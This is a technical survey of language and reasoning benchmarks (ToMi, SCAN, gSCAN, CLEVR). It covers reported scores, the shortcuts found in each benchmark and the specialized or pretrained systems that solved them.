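Le and colleagues built the ToMi benchmark by replacing the three templates with one randomized generator, which produces a story first and then records its type. They discarded surplus stories until the types were balanced, so a word such as "exited" no longer reveals a story's type. The generator also adds irrelevant people, places and opinions ("Oliver dislikes the kitchen"), shuffles the order in which people leave, return and move things, and varies whose beliefs the questions are about.

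Every ToMi story comes with six questions: memory, reality, and a first-order and a second-order question about each of two people. A system gets credit for a story only if all six answers are right:

Joint accuracy = (1/|S|) × Σ_s Π_q 1(â_q = a_q)

Here S is the set of stories, a_q is the correct answer to question q and â_q is the system's answer. The indicator 1(...) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so one mistake makes the story's product 0. A system therefore can't earn credit for a story by answering only some kinds of question correctly, for instance by always naming the object's original place.

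The table gives the results in per cent. The Relation Network is an architecture that compares sentences in pairs.

| System | All questions | Joint | First-order, true belief | First-order, false belief | Second-order, true belief | Second-order, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 77.5 | 36.5 | | | | |
| Memory Network | 77.2 | 44.3 | 85 | 13 | 83 | 17 |
| Relation Network | 86.0 | 57.4 | 96 | 10 | 95 | 18 |
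| Entity Network | 90.6 | 66.8 | 94 | 55 | 85 | 37 |

The Memory Network and the Relation Network got nearly all the false-belief questions wrong, presumably by naming the object's real location, as three-year-olds do. Even joint accuracy partly hides this failure. The Relation Network got 57.4 per cent of stories entirely right, but since it answered so few false-belief questions correctly, most of those stories cannot have contained one. The Entity Network's scores on false-belief questions, 55 and 37 per cent, are much better but still poor for a network that can update a separate memory slot for each person and object.

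Le and colleagues add that more elaborate rules could solve ToMi, but that those rules would have to take the people in the stories into account. They regard success on ToMi as only a prerequisite for a full theory of mind.

### Solvers trained on ToMi

Within four years, ToMi was nearly solved too. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it averaged 98.5 per cent across the question types. Textual Time Travel, a modified Entity Network that Arodi and Cheung designed for theory-of-mind tasks, averaged 92.3 per cent. These are not joint scores, but both systems did well on false-belief questions, which the networks of 2019 had failed.

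Sclar and colleagues then built three sets of new stories from the same types of sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes GPT-4, which had no training on ToMi.

| Change to the stories | GPT-3 trained on ToMi | Textual Time Travel | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two episodes in two rooms | 51 | 49 | 58 | 100 |
| Three people who all matter | 68 | 65 | 62 | 100 |
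| One object, four containers | 32 | 78 | 97 | 100 |

Each object in the two-room stories has only two containers, so the trained systems did about as well as guessing between them. The changed stories allow shortcuts too. Sclar and colleagues also asked eight third-order questions about each three-person story, and the answer to six of them is the object's original container. Always naming that container would score 75 per cent, and the trained GPT-3 scored 76 per cent.

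Another test, ParaphrasedToMi, rewords the sentences, so a person who "exited" a room might instead have "tiptoed" out of it. The trained GPT-3 lost 40 points on false-belief questions and almost nothing on the others. False-belief questions depend on noticing that somebody has left, so a model that missed the reworded departures would fail on exactly these questions. GPT-3 might have tracked beliefs properly if it had recognized the departures. Unfamiliar wording in general cannot explain the difference, because the wording was equally unfamiliar for every question.

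SymbolicToM, the method in the last column, keeps a separate graph of what each person believes about the world, and another of what each person thinks each other person believes. When something happens, the program updates only the graphs of the people in the room. To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, it retrieves the graph of Bob's view of Alice's beliefs, gives the language model only the sentences in that graph, and asks where the celery is. The perfect scores therefore show that the hand-written rules for tracking beliefs fit these stories, and the language model never has to reason about Bob or Alice. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule that everyone present witnesses an event would fail in larger settings, since a person in the United States does not witness everything that happens there.

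Sclar and colleagues also found faults in ToMi. In one story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver, still in the yard, moves an object. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80 per cent of human participants gave ToMi's official answer about Ethan's belief. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20 per cent did, probably because pantries are usually in kitchens. Each version had at most 20 participants, but the result suggests that a perfect score partly requires learning the generator's conventions. Sclar and colleagues added sentences saying where each container was and corrected some mislabelled second-order questions.

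### Language models without training on the test

The question arose again with large pretrained models, which could answer false-belief questions without any training on ToMi. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the best-known dispute, which concerned handwritten stories. Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new ones and found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent so that its owner could see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 often still attributed a false belief to the owner. The review notes that the models have never seen a transparent bag, which may help explain the error.

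GPT-4's results on ToMi are similarly uneven. In tests by Sclar and colleagues, it correctly answered every memory and reality question and 73 per cent of first-order false-belief questions. On second-order questions, it did better with false beliefs (64 per cent) than with true ones (36 per cent), the reverse of the pattern in the 2019 networks. So it was not just reporting where the object was. It may have been too ready to assume that a character was mistaken, because psychologists' stories usually include a character who is.

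New stories can rule out memorized answers. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) fixes the key events of each story and generates the rest at random, so the stories are almost certainly absent from any training text. Most models did better on questions about the state of the world than on those about beliefs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models which reason before answering cope better with changes, but notes that models do worse on ParaphrasedToMi than on the original ToMi.

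### Shortcuts and belief tracking in newer benchmarks

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from small language models trained on newer benchmarks. One of these, Hi-ToM, generates stories from templates and asks about beliefs nested up to four deep. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its first- to third-order questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model scored 73 per cent on first-order questions, 78 on second-order, 87 on third-order and 94 on fourth-order, which it had never seen in training. People find more deeply nested questions harder. On OpenToM, a collection of more natural stories written by a language model, the model scored 59.9 per cent, compared with 59.2 before training.

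Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, offer a likely explanation. If the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule scores 95 per cent on Hi-ToM overall and 99 per cent on third- and fourth-order questions. It is close to the intended reasoning for first-order questions, but for higher-order ones it ignores everyone except the first person named.

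Researchers checked eight benchmarks by asking a language model to propose shortcuts, then running each proposal as a program. Four benchmarks, including ToMi, had serious shortcuts. The case against ToMi is the weakest, because the rules they describe for it answer only questions about where the object is now or was at the beginning. These are control questions, which do not require a theory of mind. On ExploreToM, two rules, one of which names the last container mentioned, reach 87 per cent. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM raised its score there from 62 to about 95 per cent but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 44 to about 35 per cent.

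There is also evidence that models can learn something better than shortcuts. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on Hi-ToM-style stories and ExploreToM together, then tested them on ToMi. The 7-billion-parameter models' scores rose from about 55 per cent to between 74 and 81, while GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 62 without such training. One of the trained models wrote out who had seen what, mostly coherently. When Lu and colleagues removed its conclusions and gave the remaining reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, that model did much better on fourth-order questions. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, although a note of where the object was when the first person left would have been enough to answer most of these questions.

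Other results from the same experiments weaken the case that the models learned theory of mind. A model with 1.5 billion parameters cut the length of its responses by 88 per cent while its score on Hi-ToM doubled to 79 per cent. Models trained only on the correct answers, with no reward for reasoning, did as well as the rest. ToMi also uses the same basic events as Hi-ToM (people enter, leave and move things), so the gain on ToMi required less generalization than a gain on OpenToM would have.

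Zhong and colleagues raised scores on OpenToM by training models on it directly. A model trained only on its first-order questions scored 74 per cent on second-order ones, up from 46 before training. Another model, trained on both orders, lost less than two points when the stories were set in a hospital instead of a household. These results are consistent with a real but limited ability to track beliefs. OpenToM had passed the team's check for shortcuts, but the check flags a rule only if it beats guessing by at least 20 points, and the team acknowledges that it may have missed some shortcuts.

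Evidence from a model's internals could separate the two readings more directly. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses items that cannot be answered through recency, copying or familiar story templates. It attributes the separation of belief from reality to how a model routes information through a shared internal slot, and finds that nested beliefs reuse the slot used for first-order beliefs. A model could have this mechanism and still answer most Hi-ToM questions without using it.

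## SCAN: navigation commands as a test of compositional generalization

bAbI and ToM-bAbI came with in-distribution tests, and critics had to build the harder variants later. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a benchmark that included out-of-distribution tests from the start. SCAN consists of short commands, such as "jump twice", that a system must translate into a sequence of actions. Standard recurrent networks failed its hardest test almost completely, yet by 2020 several specialized systems had passed it. Once such a test is public, designers know how its items differ from the training items and can build a system for that difference.

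Since the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others had argued that neural networks only learn associations, and so cannot explain how people combine familiar words in new ways. For example, a person who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni created SCAN to test whether modern networks could do the same.

### A small command language

SCAN has 13 words and six actions. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each produce the action of the same name. "Turn" produces only a left or right turn, written LTURN or RTURN.

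| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over |
| x twice | x x |
| x thrice | x x x |
| x and y | x y |
| x after y | y x |

The command "turn left after jump twice" translates to JUMP JUMP LTURN. "Turn left" gives LTURN, "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP, and whatever follows "after" is carried out first.

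The language is finite and easy to count. "Turn" needs a direction and can take "opposite", "around" or neither, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 phrases. Each of the four verbs can stand alone or take the same six endings, which makes 4 × 7 = 28 more. Any of these 34 phrases can occur once, twice or thrice, so there are 102 in all. A command is either one of them or two joined by "and" or "after":

102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910

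### What each split withholds

Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets at random, by the length of the action sequence, and by withholding from training most uses of one primitive command, either "jump" or "turn left". *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) added splits that withhold a template, such as every command that combines a verb with "around right". The table shows the percentage accuracy of the LSTM that did best overall in the original study.

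| Split | Commands in the test set | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth | 99.7 |
| Length | Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 13.8 |
| Turn left | All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.0 |
| Jump | All longer commands containing "jump" | 0.08 |
| Jump around right | All containing that phrase | 98.4 |
| Right | All with a verb directly followed by "right" | 23.5 |
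| Opposite right | All with a verb and "opposite right" | 47.6 |
| Around right | All with a verb and "around right" | 2.5 |

In the jump split, the training set contains the bare command "jump" and the 13,203 commands that do not mention jumping. The network is trained to translate "turn left after run twice" into RUN RUN LTURN and "jump" into JUMP. The test set contains the other 7,706 commands, including "turn left after jump twice". Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the network had ample opportunity to learn it.

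### How the recurrent networks failed

On the random split, the network did generalize to new commands, but mostly by recombining phrases it had seen in training. Nearly every SCAN command joins two of the same 102 phrases, so a network that has learned the phrases and the two joining words can handle almost any command. Even when Lake and Baroni trained on 2 per cent of the commands, every phrase in the test set, alone or as half of a longer command, had also appeared in training, eight times on average. The network got 54 per cent of the test commands right with this training set and about 93 per cent with one twice the size.

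In the typical run on the jump split, the network got two longer commands right, both beginning with a plain "jump" followed by "and". Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal summaries of different commands on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in direction. The closest commands to "run" were "look" at 0.73 and "walk" at 0.65, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had learned what "jump" means as a standalone command, but not that it is a word like "run".

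The "turn left" result supports this explanation. LTURN appears in the answers to many training commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence about how that action fits into longer sequences, whereas JUMP appeared only by itself. The network scored 90 per cent on "turn left" but still made some strange errors. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and got "jump right and turn left" wrong, which is hard to imagine in a person who understands both phrases.

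The jump split may not give a learner enough to go on. The networks start with no knowledge of English, and nothing in the training set shows that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". A person would assume that it does, but a learner without that assumption could reasonably treat "jump" as a word that only occurs alone. Lake and Baroni concede that the set-up may be too opaque, and they tried adding some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, a network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining ones right; with 32, it got 88.4 per cent. A few examples helped a great deal, although a system that had learned the rules should have needed fewer.

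Loula and colleagues raise the same doubt about the jump split, which they say arguably tests how quickly a network learns new words more than it tests compositionality. Their own splits use only words that the network knows well. In one experiment, they kept the test commands fixed, all of them containing "jump around right", and varied the number of other verbs that appeared with "around right" in training. The network failed when there were none but was nearly perfect when there was one. Because the test commands did not change, their length and vocabulary cannot explain the difference. The network could extend a pattern from one verb to another but could not work out "around right" from "around left" and "right", though the training set contained many examples of both.

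There was fairly good evidence that these LSTMs could not generalize compositionally, but it was less clear how far the result applied to other neural networks. A convolutional network that Dessì and Baroni tested in 2019 scored 69.2 per cent on the jump split without being designed specifically for SCAN. However, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), its errors were unsystematic, which suggests that it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

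### What the specialized solvers were given

Lake and Baroni had warned that special copying mechanisms, or special treatment of new words, might solve SCAN without helping elsewhere. Many later systems built in some version of what the LSTM lacked. The percentage scores in the table come from two comparisons, *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) and *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020).

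| System | Supplied in advance | Jump | Around right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention | Separate streams for word order and word meaning | 91.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| Primitive substitution | The same separation, more strictly enforced | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| Equivariant network | Symmetry under swapping verbs | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |
| GECA | Recombined training examples | 87 | 82 | |
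| Meta seq2seq | Training on reshuffled versions of SCAN | 99.95 | 98.7 | 16.6 |
| Synth | Training on grammars similar to SCAN's | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LANE | Two modules, one to break up commands and one to translate the pieces | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NeSS | A stack machine with operations for joining sequences | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Syntactic attention, by Russin and colleagues, encodes each word twice. One encoding ignores the rest of the sentence, so "jump" has the same meaning wherever it occurs. The other is computed from the words in order and determines only which word's meaning to use next. A network trained on "jump" alone can therefore use the same meaning in "jump twice". Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 27 points. Li and colleagues reduced this variation in their primitive substitution model by limiting how much information the encodings could carry.

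Gordon and colleagues built the symmetry between verbs directly into their network. If g swaps two verbs in a command x, and also swaps the corresponding actions in the output, the network f must satisfy

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

A network that translates "run twice" as RUN RUN must then translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP. However, the designers have to specify by hand which words and actions correspond, and this is the information that the jump split leaves out.

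GECA, by Andreas, changes the training data without changing the network. It finds fragments that occur in similar surroundings and swaps them to make new examples. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it can make "the wug danced". Some swaps add bad examples to the training data.

The meta-learning systems train on many small tasks so that they learn how to pick up new ones. In Lake's version, the tasks are copies of SCAN in which the verbs have exchanged meanings, so "jump" might mean LOOK. Each task comes with a few examples that reveal the current meanings, and the network must use them because the old meanings no longer apply. Synth, by Nye and colleagues, writes out a complete grammar from the examples. It trains on grammars with 4 to 9 rules for single words and 3 to 7 rules for combining them, ranges chosen to resemble SCAN. At test time, it tries many candidate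 grammars and keeps one that fits the examples. Without this search, it scored 3.5 per cent on the jump split and zero on the length split.

Although these methods are quite different, most of them give the system the same information, that verbs are interchangeable. That is enough for the "jump" split but helps very little on the length split, where five of the eight systems either stayed near 20 per cent or have no reported result.

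### A symbolic machine run by a network

Chen and colleagues' system, NeSS, needed neither extra training tasks nor a search at test time. Its network issues instructions to a stack machine, a simple program that keeps unfinished work in a pile and returns to it later, and the machine builds the action sequence. The instructions include reading the next word, replacing words with actions, and joining stored sequences. For "jump twice", the network has the machine replace "jump" with JUMP and then join that item to itself. Once the network has learned to handle "twice" this way, the same instruction works for an item of any length.

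The network has to discover useful instructions without seeing examples of them. Chen and colleagues start with short commands and search for instructions that produce the right answer, preferring those that build it from parts. Otherwise the network could fit the training data perfectly by mapping each whole command to its answer in one step, without learning how to compose.

A second component sorts words into categories. If two commands lead to the same series of instructions, the words in corresponding positions go into the same category. Without this component, NeSS reached 100 per cent accuracy on the length split in only two of five runs and about 20 per cent in the others. Chen and colleagues give the example of "jump around right thrice", which is absent from the training set because it needs 24 actions. The correct method is to work out "jump around right" first and repeat the result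 three times. Without the categories, NeSS could apply "thrice" to "right" first and produce 16 actions. Putting "twice" and "thrice" in one category lets NeSS apply the correct order of operations from commands it has seen.

NeSS has a better claim to have learned composition than the systems with a built-in verb symmetry, because it learned the categories itself. It also scored 100 per cent on an invented-word task with 14 training examples, where people averaged 84.3 per cent. But its designers supplied the stack machine. The experiments show that a network can learn to run a machine whose operations are well suited to the problem, which is easier than finding those operations.

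### From SCAN to CFQ

Furrer and colleagues tested whether the gains on SCAN carried over to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a larger benchmark that Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2020. A CFQ question might ask which art director of a certain film was the parent of a certain person. The system has to turn the question into a formal query for Freebase, a large database of facts. As in SCAN, a program generates the examples, but CFQ's sentences are much closer to ordinary English.

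CFQ also has a more systematic way of making the test set differ from the training set. Its generator records the rules behind each example, called atoms, and the combinations of rules, called compounds. An algorithm then chooses a split in which the atoms are about equally common in the training and test sets, while the compounds differ as much as possible. Keysers and colleagues made these maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits for SCAN as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, for T5, the number of parameters.

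| System | SCAN, jump | SCAN, length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| Primitive substitution | 98.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| T5-small, no pretraining | 1.4 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small, 60 million | 84.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-11B, 11 billion | 98.3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |

Primitive substitution scored 98.8 per cent on the jump split but only 2.0 per cent on SCAN's MCD split. This drop is more informative than the model's low score on CFQ, because both SCAN splits use the same words, actions and grammar. Its success on the jump split reflected an ability to substitute one verb for another, and the MCD split requires more than that. On CFQ, the model also had a disadvantage that had little to do with generalization. It assumes that every output symbol corresponds to some input word,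 but database queries contain symbols that don't, so Furrer and colleagues had to add artificial words to the questions to make it run.

They conclude that the gains of the two specialized architectures they tested do not transfer to CFQ. But only one of the two was designed for SCAN. The other came from research on training networks to learn algorithms, and it also failed SCAN's jump split. They did not test LANE or Synth on CFQ because both would first need substantial changes. LANE might have been an exception, since it had scored 100 per cent on SCAN's MCD split.

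Pretraining raised the jump score of the small T5 from 1.4 to 84.1 per cent, and the larger versions nearly solved the split. T5 was pretrained on a lot of English text in which "jump" and "walk" occur in similar places, so it starts out having learned that the two words are used alike, which the LSTM could not learn from the training set. Furrer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Pretraining also improved scores on CFQ, so it helps with more than this one similarity. But T5-11B still got fewer than half of the CFQ test questions and only 49.2 per cent of the "around right" commands correct, and pretraining made T5 worse on the length split.

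The comparison also exposed a problem with SCAN as a test. The ordinary Transformer scored 92.0 per cent on the "right" split and 3.0 per cent on "opposite right", whereas the LSTM scored 23.5 and 47.6 per cent. If both splits measured one general ability to recombine words, they should produce the same ranking of the two models.

### Putting the commands in a grid world

SCAN's commands mean the same thing in every context, unlike ordinary phrases such as "the small circle", which may refer to different circles depending on what else is in view. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) therefore placed an agent in a grid of coloured shapes and gave it commands such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously". The system receives the command and a description of the grid, and must produce exactly the right actions.

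Ruis and colleagues named the benchmark gSCAN, for "grounded SCAN". They tested an LSTM-based network with and without GECA. The table's last column shows a later result from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). All scores are the percentage of sequences that were exactly correct.

| Split | Withheld from training | Baseline | With GECA | Later Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
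| A | Nothing systematic | 97.7 | 87.6 | 99.95 |
| B | Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0 | 34.9 | 99.9 |
| C | Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| D | Targets to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0 | 33.2 | 99.0 |
| F | Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5 | 86.0 | 99.98 |
| G | "Cautiously", except for one example | 0 | | 0 |
| H | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 11.8 | 22.2 |

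Ruis and colleagues wrote that their gSCAN results suggest that SCAN's solvers "largely exploit artifacts" of SCAN. The evidence is good for GECA, which they tested. It raised the score on red squares, where swapping colours and shapes is valid, but lowered it on the random split, because verbs and adverbs in gSCAN are not interchangeable. Ruis and colleagues did not run the other solvers, which they considered inapplicable without major extensions, and relied on argument instead. The equivariant network assumes that changing a word changes only the matching action, but in gSCAN changing "red" to "blue" can send the agent to a different square by a different route. Lake's meta-learning needs word meanings that can be reshuffled, and it is unclear what to reshuffle in gSCAN. These are good reasons to think the methods depend on SCAN's form.

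gSCAN turned out to have an artifact of its own. When a command mentions a small red circle, the generator always places two red circles of different sizes in the grid. A system that ignores "small" can pick one at random and be right half the time. The baseline scored 53 per cent on such commands in split E, so its 35 per cent overall did not mean that it partly understood "small".

### How far gSCAN was solved

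Progress on gSCAN was quick. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020), in *Think before you act*, had the network predict the target's location before moving, and fed that prediction into the later steps. Scores rose to about 87 per cent on yellow squares and 81 per cent on red ones, but stayed at about 50 per cent on the size split, the level expected from guessing between two circles.

A year later, Qiu and colleagues used a general-purpose Transformer in which the command and the grid could influence each other. It scored 99 per cent or more on five of the eight splits, including the one about size, and beat several architectures designed for gSCAN. The half-right guess cannot produce a score that high, so the network did use size relative to the other circles.

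In two of the three splits it failed, G and H, which test adverbs, the agent stopped at the right object 98 and 88 per cent of the time but produced the wrong actions on the way. In the third, with targets to the south-west, it often reached the right row or column but never the right square. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) describes the difference between these splits and the others as one between new combinations in the output and new combinations in the input. A red square is a new input combination, but once the network has found the square, walking there requires nothing new. Pulling while spinning requires a series of actions that never occurred in training. Qiu and colleagues note that this is the same difficulty SCAN presented, and it has little to do with the grid.

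The five good scores also seem to have depended partly on the amount of training data. gSCAN has 18 words and about 360,000 training examples, and on most splits the Transformer's accuracy fell significantly when it had less than about 40 per cent of those examples. Qiu and colleagues then built a new task with commands such as "walk to the blue square north of the red circle". Two-way attention, which had greatly improved scores on the original splits, raised in-distribution accuracy on the new random split from 92.7 to 94.7 per cent. But it lowered accuracy from about 87 per cent to between 50 and 59 per cent when the test used relative positions withheld from training.

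Another Transformer, in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022), still failed splits D, G and H. Spilsbury and colleagues had a model generate related commands for the same grid, work out their actions and use them as examples for the command in question. For a command to pull while spinning, the examples could include pulling in other ways and doing other actions while spinning. They report a large improvement on one previously unsolved split. They trained everything from scratch because a pretrained model might already have seen the test.

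### The direction of translation and the number of verbs

Some of the original conclusions about networks also depended on details of SCAN that have nothing to do with composition. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), who included one of SCAN's two designers, found that the actions in an answer hardly depend on each other. The command determines each action, so a network gains little from access to its own previous output. In ordinary translation, each word has to fit the words before it. When they removed this access, the network's score on the "turn left" split rose from 59.1 to 90.8 per cent in the figures that Furrer and colleagues collect, but its score on the "jump" split did not improve.

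Their remedy was NACS, which reverses SCAN by having the system read the actions and produce a command. This is harder because one sequence can have several descriptions. LTURN LTURN could be "turn left twice", "turn opposite left" or "turn left and turn left", and a system that begins with one of these has to finish it consistently. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on NACS, although the two contain the same commands, actions and underlying rules. A system that had learned those rules in a general way might be expected to use them in both directions. But people often understand more of a language than they can produce, so failing on NACS doesn't by itself prove that a model succeeded on SCAN without learning the rules.

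SCAN also has only four verbs, so in the jump split the network sees just three that combine with other words, which is little evidence for a general class of verbs. In 2022, Patel and colleagues added more primitive verbs to the training data and found that ordinary networks, including Transformers, then generalized almost perfectly to the withheld verb without built-in symmetry or pretraining. Kagitha had reported preliminary results in the same direction two years earlier.

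This result weakens the original conclusion about neural networks more than any specialized solver does. The 2017 LSTMs failed partly because the training set made it easy to memorize each verb separately. Similarly, T5 recovered most of its lost accuracy on bAbI after training on more varied stories. In both cases, a failure attributed to the model came at least partly from narrow training data. However, the added verbs do not address the length split, and people do not seem to need dozens of examples before they will say "dax twice".

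### Prompted language models and human comparisons

Two later lines of work provide the best evidence that neural networks can do what SCAN tests. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested an OpenAI large language model on SCAN without training it on the benchmark's thousands of examples. Their method, least-to-most prompting, has the model break a long command into shorter ones, translate the shortest first, and use each answer in translating the next. With 14 worked translations in the prompt, the model got at least 99 per cent right on every split, including the length split. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached about 16 per cent.

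SCAN's data have been on the web since its release, so the model may have seen them. It probably did not simply recall the answers, because a model that had memorized them should have scored higher than 16 per cent with ordinary prompting. The prompt is a larger reservation. Zhou and colleagues chose examples that show where to divide a command and how to combine the results, so the model did not have to discover that approach itself. Spilsbury and colleagues include this method among those that rely on knowledge in the language model or on special prompts about the structure of the input. The model still applied the rules correctly to commands longer than any in its prompt, which T5-11B could not do after training on the entire training set.

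Lake and Baroni returned to the question in a 2023 study in *Nature*, giving people and a small Transformer the same puzzles, in which invented words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. The Transformer had trained on many such puzzles, each with new word meanings, and it answered correctly about as often as people did, roughly four times in five. It also made similar mistakes, but its training puzzles had deliberately included some typical human errors. On SCAN, a Transformer trained by the same method got fewer than 1 per cent of commands wrong in splits that put a known word into new combinations, but it failed the length split.

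The network in this study had practised inferring a word's meaning from a few examples and combining it with other words many thousands of times. It could not have memorized the answers, because each puzzle assigned new meanings to its words. The study therefore demonstrates the target capability, within a narrow range, if that capability is recombining new words after suitable experience. It does not test whether the capability can arise in a network without such practice. The human comparison doesn't address this either, since every adult participant had decades of practice with language.

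A high SCAN score from a current language model leaves the same question open, because "jump" is a familiar English verb and the grammar is public. A more informative test would assign random meanings to invented words, generate new commands, and give the model only a few examples, as Lake and Baroni did in 2023. It should also include commands much longer than those examples, because most of the systems that mastered "jump" still failed on longer commands.

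## CLEVR: questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR requires a system to find facts in a picture, whereas SCAN has no images and gSCAN gives the system a description of its grid. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) paired 100,000 computer-rendered images with about a million generated questions in *CLEVR*. They pronounce the name "clever", in homage to Clever Hans, because they suspected that systems were answering questions about photographs by similar means. By the end of 2018, at least six systems had scored above 95 per cent on CLEVR, compared with 92.6 per cent for people. Many of these systems did much worse on later tests that used the same shapes and words in new combinations.

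### From a scene to a question

Each image shows between three and ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. An object is large or small, made of shiny metal or matt rubber, and has one of eight colours. The generator first makes a list of objects with their properties and positions, then renders the picture from that list.

Every question starts as a functional program, a series of basic operations on that list. Suppose a scene has a large green sphere in the middle, with a small red cube to its left and a small blue cube, a small red cube and a large red cylinder to its right. The question is "How many red things are to the right of the large sphere?"

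| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scene | All five objects |
| 2 | Filter by size: large | Green sphere, red cylinder |
| 3 | Filter by shape: sphere | Green sphere |
| 4 | Unique | Green sphere, now as a single object |
| 5 | Relate: right | Blue cube, right-hand red cube, red cylinder |
| 6 | Filter by colour: red | Right-hand red cube, red cylinder |
| 7 | Count | 2 |

Step 4 flags the question as faulty unless the scene has exactly one large sphere. The generator has 90 program templates, each with about four English wordings. It discards surplus questions so that each template's possible answers are about equally common.

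The human score was based on the majority answer from three crowdworkers for each of 5,500 questions. The best of the first models, which used attention to weight regions of the image, scored 68.5 per cent, but it did little better than guessing when asked whether two objects shared a property. An LSTM that saw only the question scored 47 per cent overall. It got about 12 per cent on colour questions, the same as guessing among eight colours. It got about 60 per cent on questions about whether an object existed, possibly because an object with a long description, such as "large red cube", is less likely to be in the scene. The generator had therefore removed most, but not all, of the bias found in earlier collections.

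Johnson and colleagues also found that a system could often skip part of the program. In the example above, a system can get the answer, 2, by counting the red things in the right half of the image, without finding the sphere. When the researchers excluded questions that a system could answer from absolute position, the attention model did significantly worse on questions about an object's properties. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations meant.

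They also warned against treating accuracy on CLEVR as a goal in itself, because a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well and still fail in real settings. They recommended using the benchmark together with other visual question answering data.

### Three networks that learned from answers

The Relation Network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, applied to CLEVR, compares every object with every other:

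answer = f( Σ_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q) )

Here o_i and o_j are two objects and q is an encoding of the question. The function g computes how the two objects are related, and f turns the sum over all pairs into an answer. Because the network is not given the objects' positions, it treats each cell of a grid over the image as an object. It scored 95.5 per cent, which Santoro and colleagues called super-human. The comparison of pairs is built into the architecture, so the network only had to learn what to compare. The same design passed 18 of the 20 bAbI tasks, but it got most of ToMi's false-belief questions wrong.

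Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used more general components. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. A recurrent network reads the question and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each map F:

new F = γF + β

A γ of zero switches the map off, and a large γ makes it more prominent. The question can therefore change which patterns the rest of the network responds to. FiLM scored 97.7 per cent.

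In one variant, Perez and colleagues removed every operation that let one image location pass information to another, and the score fell only to 95.3 per cent. The image features came from a pretrained network and may already have described each location's surroundings, so this variant could still have used spatial relations. But the result shows that a network can do very well on CLEVR without an obvious way to move from one object to the next, which is what the program does.

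Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built successive steps into their network, MAC, which applies the same cell 12 times. At each step, one part of the cell selects words from the question, another attends to matching regions of the image, and a third combines the information from those regions with the result so far. To find a cylinder by its position relative to a sphere that is in front of a blue block, MAC can attend to the block first, then the sphere, then the cylinder.

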